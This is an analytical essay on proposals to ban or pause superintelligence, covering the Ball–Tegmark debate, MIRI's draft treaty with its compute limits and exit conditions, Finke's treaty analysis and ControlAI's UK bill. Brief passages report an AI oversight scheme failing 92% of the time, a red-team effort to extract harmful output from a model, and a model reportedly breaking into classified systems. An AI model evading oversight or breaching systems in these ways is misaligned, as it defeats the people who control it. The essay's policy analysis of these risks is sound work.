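The remark makes sense on Ball's premises. A permanent ban requires no evidence of safety, so nobody would get an exemption to collect it. But governments would have to enforce either kind of ban worldwide, so half of his complaint would remain. I expect most critics would find a permanent ban harder to accept than a conditional one, whatever Ball himself would have done.

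According to Bhatti's summary of the debate with Ball in *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?* (2025), Tegmark replied that makers of dangerous products such as drugs, aircraft and reactors must meet safety standards, and nobody calls that tyranny. He added that such rules make safety profitable, because the first company to meet the standard gets the market.

The comparison does not explain how to get the evidence. As Ball argues, aircraft makers and drug companies build first and prove safety afterwards. Test pilots fly a prototype aircraft long before a regulator certifies the model to carry passengers. Only the reactor rule requires proof in advance, and it relies on the kind of theory that AI researchers lack.

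The comparison is a stronger answer to Ball's fear of a single state-approved project. Hundreds of companies test drugs under permit at the same time, and no world authority makes all the drugs. Simeon, another participant in the online argument, made this point when he said that governments ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. A law could likewise license several AI companies to do controlled research. However, Tegmark also believes that society may not survive the first serious mistake with superintelligence. Each extra licence would be another chance to make that mistake, so a regulator who agreed with him would want very few builders, possibly one, which is close to the arrangement Ball warned about.

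Ball's argument depends on there being no other way to learn enough. The signatories ask for consensus, not proof, and Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most technologies. Some evidence is already available without building a superintelligence. By Bhatti's account, Tegmark and his collaborators studied a leading proposal for control, in which people supervise a powerful AI with help from other AI systems, and found that it failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenarios.

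If a method of supervising AI fails in favourable conditions, researchers have good reason not to trust it with a much smarter system. They learn less when it works on weaker systems, because the result may not carry over. Research on weaker systems can therefore justify keeping the prohibition more easily than lifting it. If such research never justifies lifting the prohibition, governments must either keep it permanently or exempt a builder, which the statement makes no provision for.

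Scott Alexander answered Ball differently. He defended stating a shared goal before anyone has a plan for reaching it, and asked why the outcome Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball preferred practical, incremental work. Bhatti reports that Ball also worried about licensing, because a trade union or an established industry might object to an AI system that threatened jobs or profits and present this as a safety concern. Under the statement they wouldn't need to cite safety, because the public can withhold its buy-in for any reason.

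### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark later argued that people who identify with AI safety have split into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think that competition, weak regulation or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks that nobody should race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. In his experience, Camp A favours voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B favours binding standards like those for medicines. People from both camps had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and he wanted the 2025 statement to separate them.

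Tegmark did not equate Camp A with industry employees. Someone at a leading company had told him that only the professional consequences kept him from signing the statement, and Tegmark offered to add nervous employees' names only once enough of their colleagues had agreed to sign too. Camp B would permit superintelligence once somebody could design it to meet the agreed safety standards, but Tegmark acknowledged that whether this is possible is controversial.

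Several readers did not fit either camp. One thought people should try for global coordination but also invest in safety in case development is more rushed, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. This reader was annoyed that Tegmark seemed not to understand that position. Another agreed with Camp B that the world is unprepared and with Camp A that competition is extremely hard to stop. Others objected to asking people to pick a side, since such labels can create the factions they describe. A defender of the post answered that the factions already existed. This reader said that people who want to prevent superintelligence, "at least temporarily", were allied with people who do not, and thought the alliance depended on nobody spelling out the difference.

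Camp B contains a similar alliance. Bengio wants to advance safely towards superintelligence and Moore thinks it unnecessary, but Tegmark's division puts both in Camp B because neither wants to race. The division sorts people by what they want companies to do now, so it cannot show how many would accept superintelligence later. An informal poll of 39 people interested in effective altruism did separate permanent opposition from support for a pause, although it asked about human-level AI. About five people (13%) wanted such AI never to be built, while 26% wanted an immediate pause and another 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed some threshold.

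## A draft treaty to halt development, and how it would end

The people behind the 2025 statement left it to lawyers and experts to decide what a prohibition would involve. Less than four weeks later, on 18 November 2025, four researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has fifteen articles, each with notes on the reasoning behind it and on older treaties with similar provisions. The team offers the text as an example for negotiators to change and describes many of its numbers as guesses.

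The draft defines superintelligence by the harm it could do, as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a system against that definition, so the team added a presumption that anyone who breaks the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The limits apply long before AI becomes superintelligent, because the team wants to stop AI before it can automate AI research. The lead author, Aaron Scher, explained why in a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). He compared developers to someone driving towards a cliff in fog, who knows that the edge is getting closer but can't see where it is.

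### Who would run the treaty, and what it would stop

The United States and China would be the only initial members of the treaty's governing Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Below it, a technical body would keep the detailed limits up to date. Its director could change a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it. Other states could join the treaty, and a few might join the Council.

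The team estimates that if the US paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. In a separate reply to concerns about countries that refuse to sign, MIRI argues that the treaty could work without them, because a coalition that controls the advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development outside it.

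The draft's main restriction is a limit on training compute, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Either inspector could therefore stop a training run, even in the other's country. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal.

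By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit and had released the weights of many for anyone to download. The draft lets people keep using these models but bans training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A data centre with 100,000 of them could reach the upper one in under three hours. Countries would therefore have 120 days to place every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s in a declared facility. The owners would keep their property, and inspectors would check whether the chips were running old models, which would be legal, or training new ones. Slowing the connections between groups of chips would help, since training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished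 model does. If the inspectors could not tell whether the chips were running or training models, the owner would have to switch them off.

The team chose to limit computation, which inspectors can measure. It would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Why a fixed compute limit loosens by itself

Yudkowsky wanted governments to keep lowering their compute cap because algorithms improve. According to the draft treaty, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by two-thirds each year.

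Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁴ operations, the cap never changes, every developer obeys it, and this trend continues. After one year, a developer who trains at the cap gets a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. After two years, the same cap allows nine times as much effective training, and after *t* years it allows 3ᵗ times as much.

To keep abilities level, governments would have to divide the cap by three every year. It would fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years, and after a little more than four years to 10²², below which the draft leaves training unsupervised. Inspectors would then have to watch much smaller groups of chips, and eventually consumers' computers.

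Real progress is less regular. The team cites an estimate that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at once. Another such discovery could make a carefully chosen limit far too high before anyone noticed.

This is why the draft also restricts research. Governments would prohibit or supervise work on more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. For prohibited work, the ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise argues that if people could train powerful AI on consumer hardware, preventing superintelligence would require more onerous measures, which would fail sooner. In the illustration, if the ban slowed improvement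 to 20% a year, the cap would loosen by a factor of only 1.44 in two years.

It is uncertain whether a ban could achieve that. Scher called checking compliance one of the plan's weak points, and said small data centres would also be hard to find. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside companies, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. It would help that few people are involved, since the team estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. But Scher warned that this advantage disappears once AI systems do most of the research. The draft leaves people free to run existing models because, in August 2025, the team did not think these models could do much to bring superintelligence closer. That judgement is now more than a year old, and governments would have to reassess it before signing.

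Under the draft treaty, any country could request a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. The US and China could therefore each block inspections of their own territory, so the other would have to rely on its own satellites, spies and informers.

### What would stay legal

People could keep using chatbots that existed when the treaty took effect. Companies could develop self-driving cars, medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specialised AI, and the technical body could permit training above the limit for such purposes. But companies could not build more capable general-purpose models, so the treaty would stop frontier development on the day it took effect, although the draft's title mentions only superintelligence. This goes much further than the 2025 statement as Mowshowitz interpreted it, because he thought the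 statement would let companies keep building ordinary AI.

Countries would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, they could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that never signed. Yudkowsky proposed much the same in TIME in 2023. The draft adds restraints: the attacker must publicly explain what it is targeting and what would end the attack, may not annex territory, and must submit to a review by the Council.

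The team accepts that neither government would sign this today, so it sketches a gradual start in six stages, which it calls hypothetical. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. In the second, the two countries set up secure channels, exchange confidential reports each year and notify each other before large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test inspections, and in the fourth, the treaty takes effect. During the fifth, the world works on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. The sixth is titled "Safe implementation of superintelligence".

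By late 2026 the two countries had at most begun the first stage. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Donald Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail, and neither side announced a halt.

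### An unlimited treaty with unfinished conditions

The last article gives the treaty "unlimited duration", and none of the fifteen states a condition for lifting the limits. The conditions appear in the discussion that accompanies the articles, where the team suggests what governments *might* require:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving problems successfully for years;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
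- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment, the concentration of power and international instability first. The team thinks a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can cut short. One objection is that AI systems could soon do the alignment research themselves, which would make a short pause sufficient. The team replies that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, that more capable ones would be more dangerous, and that people might not be able to trust either.

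If governments signed the articles as written, they would create a permanent ban, since the text contains neither an end date nor an exit condition. The preamble weakens this slightly by opposing superintelligence "under present conditions". But the proposal as a whole is for a conditional ban, since the team explains that the treaty should last only until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Negotiators who share that aim should move the conditions from the discussion into the articles. Otherwise, a future government that wanted to keep the ban after the danger had passed could point out that it never promised to lift it.

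The draft specifies who could lift the limits. The technical body could propose a higher compute limit, and either the US or China could veto it. Repealing the ban on superintelligence itself would take an amendment, which both countries would also have to approve. All the member countries would meet every three years to review the treaty, but only the Council could amend it. When someone complained on a forum that the treaty had no exit plan, a reader pointed to this governing body, which answers who would decide but not what conditions would have to be met.

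Leaving the treaty would not free a country to build superintelligence either. A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms treaties. But it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still attack the project.

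### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Most people will never read the draft treaty but may well have seen the title of the book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Soares, "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies." Taken literally, the title makes no exception for a careful builder or a later century, so anyone who believed it in that form would have to want a permanent ban.

The book's title makes a prediction about superintelligence in general, but the full sentence, as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, covers only superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like present understanding. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty keeps the limit to present methods and makes a weaker prediction, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome. The treaty's drafters argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it.

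In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They also reject the idea that people must choose between building such minds now and never building them.

The companion site of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also gives practical reasons against a permanent ban. It predicts that researchers would eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that someone would evade the ban. The site's guess is that preventing this indefinitely would require "draconian control" of what people think and do. Even if such control weren't needed, it argues, humanity's descendants deserve to become whatever they wish to be.

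This supports the claim that even very pessimistic advocates want only a delay. But the treaty and the book differ on how the delay would end. Researchers like today's could meet the treaty team's conditions, given enough time and a good record. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the existing scientific community can solve the problem, and their plan to wait for biologically enhanced researchers is not among the treaty's suggested conditions. A government that signed the treaty because of the book might therefore disagree with MIRI's president about when to lift it.

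*Aligned to whom?*, another page on the companion site, argues that governments can agree on a ban without agreeing on whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Leaving that question open would make a treaty easier to sign, since people who want a permanent ban and people who want a delay could both support it. It would also postpone their dispute until one group wanted to lift the ban and the other did not.

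### How comparable treaties ended

Finke considers that later argument in his 2026 paper. He assumes a compute limit like MIRI's, signed by China and the members of NATO, and asks what should allow governments to raise it. For precedents, he examines arms and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017. None contains specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. They mainly set out how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

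Some arms treaties had an expiry date. The START treaty of 1991, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited their long-range nuclear weapons, was to run for fifteen years, but the Soviet Union collapsed well before the term ended. Its successor, New START, had a ten-year term, which the parties extended by five years. Russia suspended its participation during the extension, and the treaty has now expired. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the size and guns of warships that nobody had built yet, much as a compute limit would cap future AI systems. After about fourteen years, any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan did so.

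Treaties with no end date have not always lasted longer than fixed-term ones. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still do not recognise its departure. No country has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer or the latter's Montreal Protocol. However, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have accused one another of violating it, and Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin admitted to a violation on Russia's behalf.

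None of these treaties ended because its members had met an agreed goal. Governments that renounced biological weapons did not hope to return to them later, so they did not need a test for when to do so. In an AI treaty like the one MIRI proposes, many signatories would hope to build the prohibited technology eventually. They would need an exit condition more than earlier negotiators did, but would have almost no examples to copy.

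### Four criteria and seven ways out

Finke judges exit conditions by four criteria. *Accuracy* is how well a condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when people try to manipulate the condition. *Verifiability* is whether all signatories can tell that the condition has been met. *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom a country keeps to change its mind, which matters because a government that feels trapped is more likely to cheat. *Precedent* is whether something similar has worked in earlier treaties.

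He ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes that governments fear advanced AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, but expect it to bring large economic gains. Accuracy then matters most because lifting the limit too early could be catastrophic and lifting it too late would waste the gains. Governments that were less afraid would care more about sovereignty and verifiability.

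His scores are qualitative judgements. The columns follow his order of importance:

| Exit condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No harmful incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
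| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not scored | High | Not scored | Medium |

A treaty with *no condition* scores high on verifiability because there is nothing to verify. It would end only if everyone consented, which would probably mean that the danger had fallen, but it might also continue long after that. (The table gives this option a medium score for precedent, while Finke's text calls it low.)

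A *fixed date* is simple, but its main weakness is that people would plan around it. Developers who expect the treaty to expire would prepare for a burst of training the day after, and lobbyists would know when to press for or against renewal. *Withdrawal after extraordinary events* protects a country that feels threatened, but that country could withdraw even if AI had become no safer.

Another method is to count *incidents* involving the AI that people would still use during the halt. If it caused little harm, governments might feel readier to relax the limits. One database that Finke cites recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But Finke objects that a good safety record for weaker systems is weak evidence that stronger ones would be safe, and that anyone who wanted the halt to continue could cause incidents deliberately. Given these objections,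 a medium score for accuracy seems generous.

Under the *global project* condition, governments would loosen the halt once they had set up a single joint developer, as MIRI's team also suggests. This would remove the race between companies, but the project would still need rules for when to stop and when to continue. Governments might also be reluctant to create an organisation powerful enough to rival them. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep everyone else's limits in place by staying out.

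*Progress in preparedness* is the only condition that scores high on accuracy. It covers alignment and other safety research, protection against cyberattacks, and plans for sudden unemployment, which each government might have to submit in a set format. The difficulty is deciding how much progress is enough.

Under the last option, governments would restrict AI now and later specify the conditions for lifting the restrictions. Countries also acted in stages to protect the ozone layer. They first committed to research in the Vienna Convention, and two years later agreed on binding cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for restrictions to wait, so he would postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

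### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke builds on this last option. He recommends a five-year treaty that governments could extend by two years if they had not agreed on exit conditions. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Governments would decide whether to accept them, because Finke expects some governments to be more worried than others and wants to avoid conditions that are too strict or too lax. If agreement among all the governments looked too unlikely, the treaty could let a smaller group of signatories decide.

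Both MIRI's draft and Finke's plan depend on governments agreeing, but if they don't, MIRI's draft keeps the limits in place and Finke's plan lets them expire. Under MIRI's draft, either the US or China can keep the limits by refusing to loosen them. Under Finke's plan, a government that wants the limits to end can reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse the extension.

The compute limit would also need lowering in the meantime. If methods improved threefold each year, as in the earlier illustration, an unchanged limit would allow 243 times as much effective training by the end of the five years. Finke accepts that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, since better data and algorithms would keep improving the models.

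A single country could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke based that figure on the scenario he thought most likely to make a country leave, in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the legal limit and begins to build a data centre for them. The signatories need to be free to respond before it catches up. The fastest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt frontier data centre was twelve months, but the fastest actual construction of a frontier facility took about four, so he chose four. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

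In that fastest case, MIRI's twelve-month notice period would keep a country bound by the limits for eight months after its rival had finished building. MIRI's team wants the longer period so that inspectors have time to remove or disable the departing country's chips. The team also assumes that the coalition could stop the rival by other means, whereas Finke assumes that the coalition might not know about the data centre in advance. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI.

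A short notice period carries a risk that he does not discuss. If the US gave notice, China would probably do the same, since it would have little reason to keep its own limits while an American company prepared to exceed them. The halt could then collapse within months, regardless of what the organisation had learned about safety.

### What if the experts decide?

Advocates mention expert consensus more readily than any other condition for ending a halt. The 2025 statement requires it, MIRI's team suggests it, and Finke considers it as a way to measure preparedness. He imagines the signatories appointing a council of AI safety experts who would meet regularly and whose approval would relax the limits.

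Choosing the council's members would be difficult. If the US and China each appointed half, each could pick people who would vote as it wished. If scientists chose the members instead, someone would first have to decide which scientists could take part. An employee of an AI company may profit from a higher limit, while a researcher who has spent years warning of extinction may find it hard to announce that the danger has passed. Excluding both would rule out many of the people who know most about the subject.

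The voting rule also affects when the halt could end. If a council of twelve had to agree unanimously, one member could keep the halt in place forever. Under a simple majority, seven members could end it even if the other five still expected everyone to die, which most people would not call a consensus.

Governments could ask the council to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limits. But a government that cared more about unemployment than the council's experts did, or was willing to accept more risk, would resent being bound by their answer. Finke therefore considers narrower tasks, such as judging whether researchers have solved a list of agreed problems, as mathematicians judge a proof.

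Narrow tests are easier to judge, but they are also easier to pass for the wrong reasons. Finke describes a test of one AI system's defences in which people with a strong incentive to succeed spent 3,000 hours trying to extract harmful output. They often succeeded on single questions, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A council that saw only the first result might have voted to raise the limit.

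Companies that wanted to resume training would spend their money on whatever the council measured, whether or not it made AI safer. Others would spend money to keep the limits. Under MIRI's draft, for example, the owner of the best model trained before the treaty could keep selling it while the law stopped anyone from training a better one. That owner would benefit from every year the experts failed to agree, and could fund research that emphasised the remaining doubts.

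The experts might never agree. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. He thinks opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent, but a successful halt could slow that convergence. Ball's objection to waiting for proof also applies to waiting for consensus, because the treaty forbids the stronger systems most likely to change the experts' minds. The objection is weaker in this case, since experts can agree on a good theory before anyone has fully tested it.

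In a deadlock, Finke's plan would remove the limits after seven years at most, even if half the experts still expected a catastrophe. MIRI's draft would keep them, even if the fears were exaggerated and people were dying of diseases that better AI could have cured. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously will prefer MIRI's default, because extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can lift a halt that has lasted too long.

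But that default may not hold. Even Yudkowsky and Soares expect any ban to fail eventually, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If the experts never agree, the halt could end when one government stops trusting the others to obey it, and developers would then be rushing to build superintelligence.

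## ControlAI's twenty-year plan and its British bill

ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence, has published a plan and a separate bill. Only the plan covers anything beyond the prohibition. MIRI's team, by contrast, published its draft treaty together with its thoughts on ending the halt.

In its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI assumed that AI could cause human extinction and proposed a three-phase response meant to deal with the danger for at least twenty years. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. If they do this properly, nobody should be able to build superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, "Stability", they create international institutions so that these measures survive quarrels between great powers and attempts by rogue states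 or private groups to build superintelligence. Phase 2, "Flourishing", is mainly scientific. Researchers would develop a science of intelligence, ways to measure it and methods of making AI safe by design, as a foundation for "transformative" AI (powerful enough to remake society) that stays under human control. ControlAI hopes that this would then lead to an end to disease and extreme poverty, almost unlimited energy, longer lives and space travel.

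The twenty years are the minimum time for which ControlAI's measures should work, not a date when they expire. ControlAI also doesn't promise that superintelligence will follow Phase 2. AI that is transformative and under control could be a superintelligence that people have learned to direct, or something much weaker. ControlAI writes at one point of preventing "rogue" superintelligence, which suggests that it might accept one that is under control, but it doesn't describe one. Still, an organisation that wanted to end AI progress for good would not need a phase that prepares for more powerful AI.

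### What the bill prohibits

ControlAI drafted its bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. ControlAI had written the full text, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, before the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported the introduction in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and the definition of superintelligence it quoted is the same as in ControlAI's text except that "capabilities" has become "capability".

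The draft bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

On this definition, an AI that surpassed every mathematician but posed no threat to the state would not be a superintelligence, while a much narrower system that did pose such a threat might be. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive, writes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that the head of the US National Security Agency has confirmed that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. If a model could do the same to British intelligence agencies, a prosecutor could argue that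 it was able to "circumvent" them, even if it was bad at most other things.

Under the bill, it would be a crime to develop a superintelligence, or help develop one, intentionally or with reckless disregard for the risk. Intentionally deploying or operating one would also be a crime. An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it carried on. For a company with a turnover of £50 billion a year, that is up to £5 billion, plus nearly £7 million a day. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its code, its training data and the hardware, and order their destruction unless investigators needed them as evidence.

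The crimes apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the UK. A London team that did much of the research for a model trained on computers in America could therefore be guilty, but a company that moved the whole project to California would not be.

### The rules on precursors

The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor, meaning things that could lead to superintelligence.

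*Resources* are inputs that regulators can measure, and the Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one. Designated suppliers would record who bought it, how much they bought and, if known, what for. Any supplier that suspected a crime would have to report it. Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, the bill does not cap how much computing power a developer may use.

*Skills* are abilities that suggest an AI is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists four: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. An ability counts as a skill only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would prescribe precautions for developers, such as filtering training data and making sure training does not reward these abilities.

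*Accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The only one named is automating AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. An AI would still be allowed to run experiments if a person had specified or approved the aims and methods before each important stage. Researchers who intentionally worked towards an AI that set the research agenda itself would face the same penalties as people who built a superintelligence.

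The rules on skills could affect ordinary AI companies soon. Suppose a company trains a general model to write better software, and the model also becomes better at breaking into computers on its own. A court would presume that the company's work carried a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still need to show that the company had not properly considered the risk, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. If the company had also ignored a relevant precaution, that would normally be enough to prove recklessness.

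How much frontier development would remain legal therefore depends largely on regulations that nobody has written. They would have to be proportionate, and the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why they went no further than necessary. The Home Secretary could use them to nearly stop work on general-purpose models, or might require little more than cleaner training data.

The precursor rules would pose a problem for the AI that Ball imagined, which would be brilliant at mathematics and code but harmless. Its coding ability would probably make it better at hacking, and the rules would hardly allow its developers to let it choose its own AI research.

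### No expiry, licence or test

The law would take effect three months after royal assent. The draft sets no end date and includes no finding, vote or safety test that would lift the ban. No regulator could license anyone to build a superintelligence, and the prohibition binds the Crown, so government departments would have to obey it too.

Progress in safety research could loosen some of the rules on weaker systems, but it would not affect the ban on superintelligence itself. When setting precautions for weaker systems, the Home Secretary would have to consider the latest scientific evidence and better ways of reducing the risk, and would have to reassess the reasons for the precautions at least every six months.

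Under section 8(4)(a) of the draft bill, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless would have to consider any precautions the developer took beyond those required by law, but not insofar as they were designed to manage the risks of a superintelligence instead of preventing one. A company could claim credit for removing hacking manuals from its training data, but not for keeping the finished system in a sealed building with an off switch and a team checking every output.

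A developer who intentionally built a superintelligence could not use its benefits or a voluntary safety code as a defence either. Safety measures might still shorten a prison sentence, because the judge would have to consider any steps the offender had taken to "prevent, limit or mitigate" the risk.

The draft avoids Ball's objection to a ban "until proven safe". Under the draft, no proof of safety could make a superintelligence legal, so nobody would need an exemption to collect such proof.

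### Would a controllable superintelligence be illegal?

Suppose that in 2045 a British laboratory builds an AI that is better than people at everything. It has obeyed every instruction for ten years, and engineers can show that it will always shut down when told to. It could also disable every police force in the country if its owners ordered it to.

The laboratory's lawyers would say that the system is not something that "can" cause damage, because reliable controls prevent it from doing any. Prosecutors would answer that the definition concerns the system's capabilities, which its owners or a thief could use. The prosecutors have the better argument, because the draft's definition of superintelligence does not require that an AI can use its capabilities without meaningful human direction. The drafters could easily have added that limit, since they applied it to hacking and the other precursor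 skills.

An earlier proposal by ControlAI and Sobel did include escape from oversight in its description of superintelligence. Sobel and other MPs tabled it in March 2026 as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, and it would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Under that wording, the laboratory's obedient system would not be a superintelligence, because it cannot escape oversight. ControlAI left escape from oversight out of the definition in the later bill.

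Even if a court accepted the laboratory's reading of the definition, it would probably find that the laboratory's staff had committed crimes while building the system. A system better than people at everything is also better at hacking, and the laboratory could hardly have built it without deliberately improving some of the restricted skills. Letting an earlier AI direct the research would also have been a crime, even if the final system behaved well.

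Oddly, a system that could overwhelm today's police might become legal under this definition once the police had much stronger defences, because the definition compares an AI with the authorities it would have to defeat. The police would have to build those defences without a superintelligence of their own, and any AI that could still defeat them would remain illegal even if it never disobeyed.

### How Miotti and Sobel describe the aim

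Miotti does not say in his June 2026 essay whether the ban should ever end. He calls for an international prohibition because he sees "no technical solution in sight" for keeping control of AI vastly smarter than people. The words "in sight" leave open the possibility that scientists will find one later. He adds that even if one brilliant scientist did, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it. That is a reason to keep a law against careless developers after the control problem is solved, but it does not show that careful developers should be banned forever.

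Another sentence reads more like a call for a permanent ban. Miotti writes that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", developing a technology that could overpower any government's security forces and threaten humanity with extinction. A superintelligence under reliable control could still overpower a government if its owner wished, but it would not necessarily threaten extinction. Because Miotti mentions the two dangers together, it is unclear whether he would object to a system that posed only the danger to governments.

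He also discussed the subject in February on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026). The show notes describe a ban on systems that can "outsmart and overpower humans", and list his "vision", safeguards and controls on recursive self-improvement among the topics. They mention neither a time limit nor a wish to make the ban permanent, but a few lines of show notes are poor evidence on either point.

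Sobel's statements are ambiguous in a different way. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025), he proposed steering companies away from "uncontrollable superintelligence", and then suggested making "the pursuit of superintelligence illegal". The two phrases are interchangeable only if every superintelligence would be uncontrollable, so anyone who thinks that people might learn to control one would want to know which he meant. When he introduced the bill, he told MPs that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, which may change. He also told them that it would be an entity in its own right and not a tool, which sounds like a claim about superintelligence in general.

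### What peers and ministers made of a moratorium

The House of Lords had already held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* lists both among the events that followed the group's campaign. On 8 January, one peer urged ministers to prevent superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes parliamentary debates.

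On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer who thanked ControlAI for its support, asked what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to the record on Parallel Parliament, he also wanted safeguards so that development "proceeds only in a safe and controllable manner", so he evidently expected it to continue. The Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium until engineers could build wisdom and love into machines and shut them down safely. The second condition is easier to test than the first. Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, urged the government to lead efforts to prohibit superintelligence and cited the 2025 statement, including its demand for scientific and public consensus.

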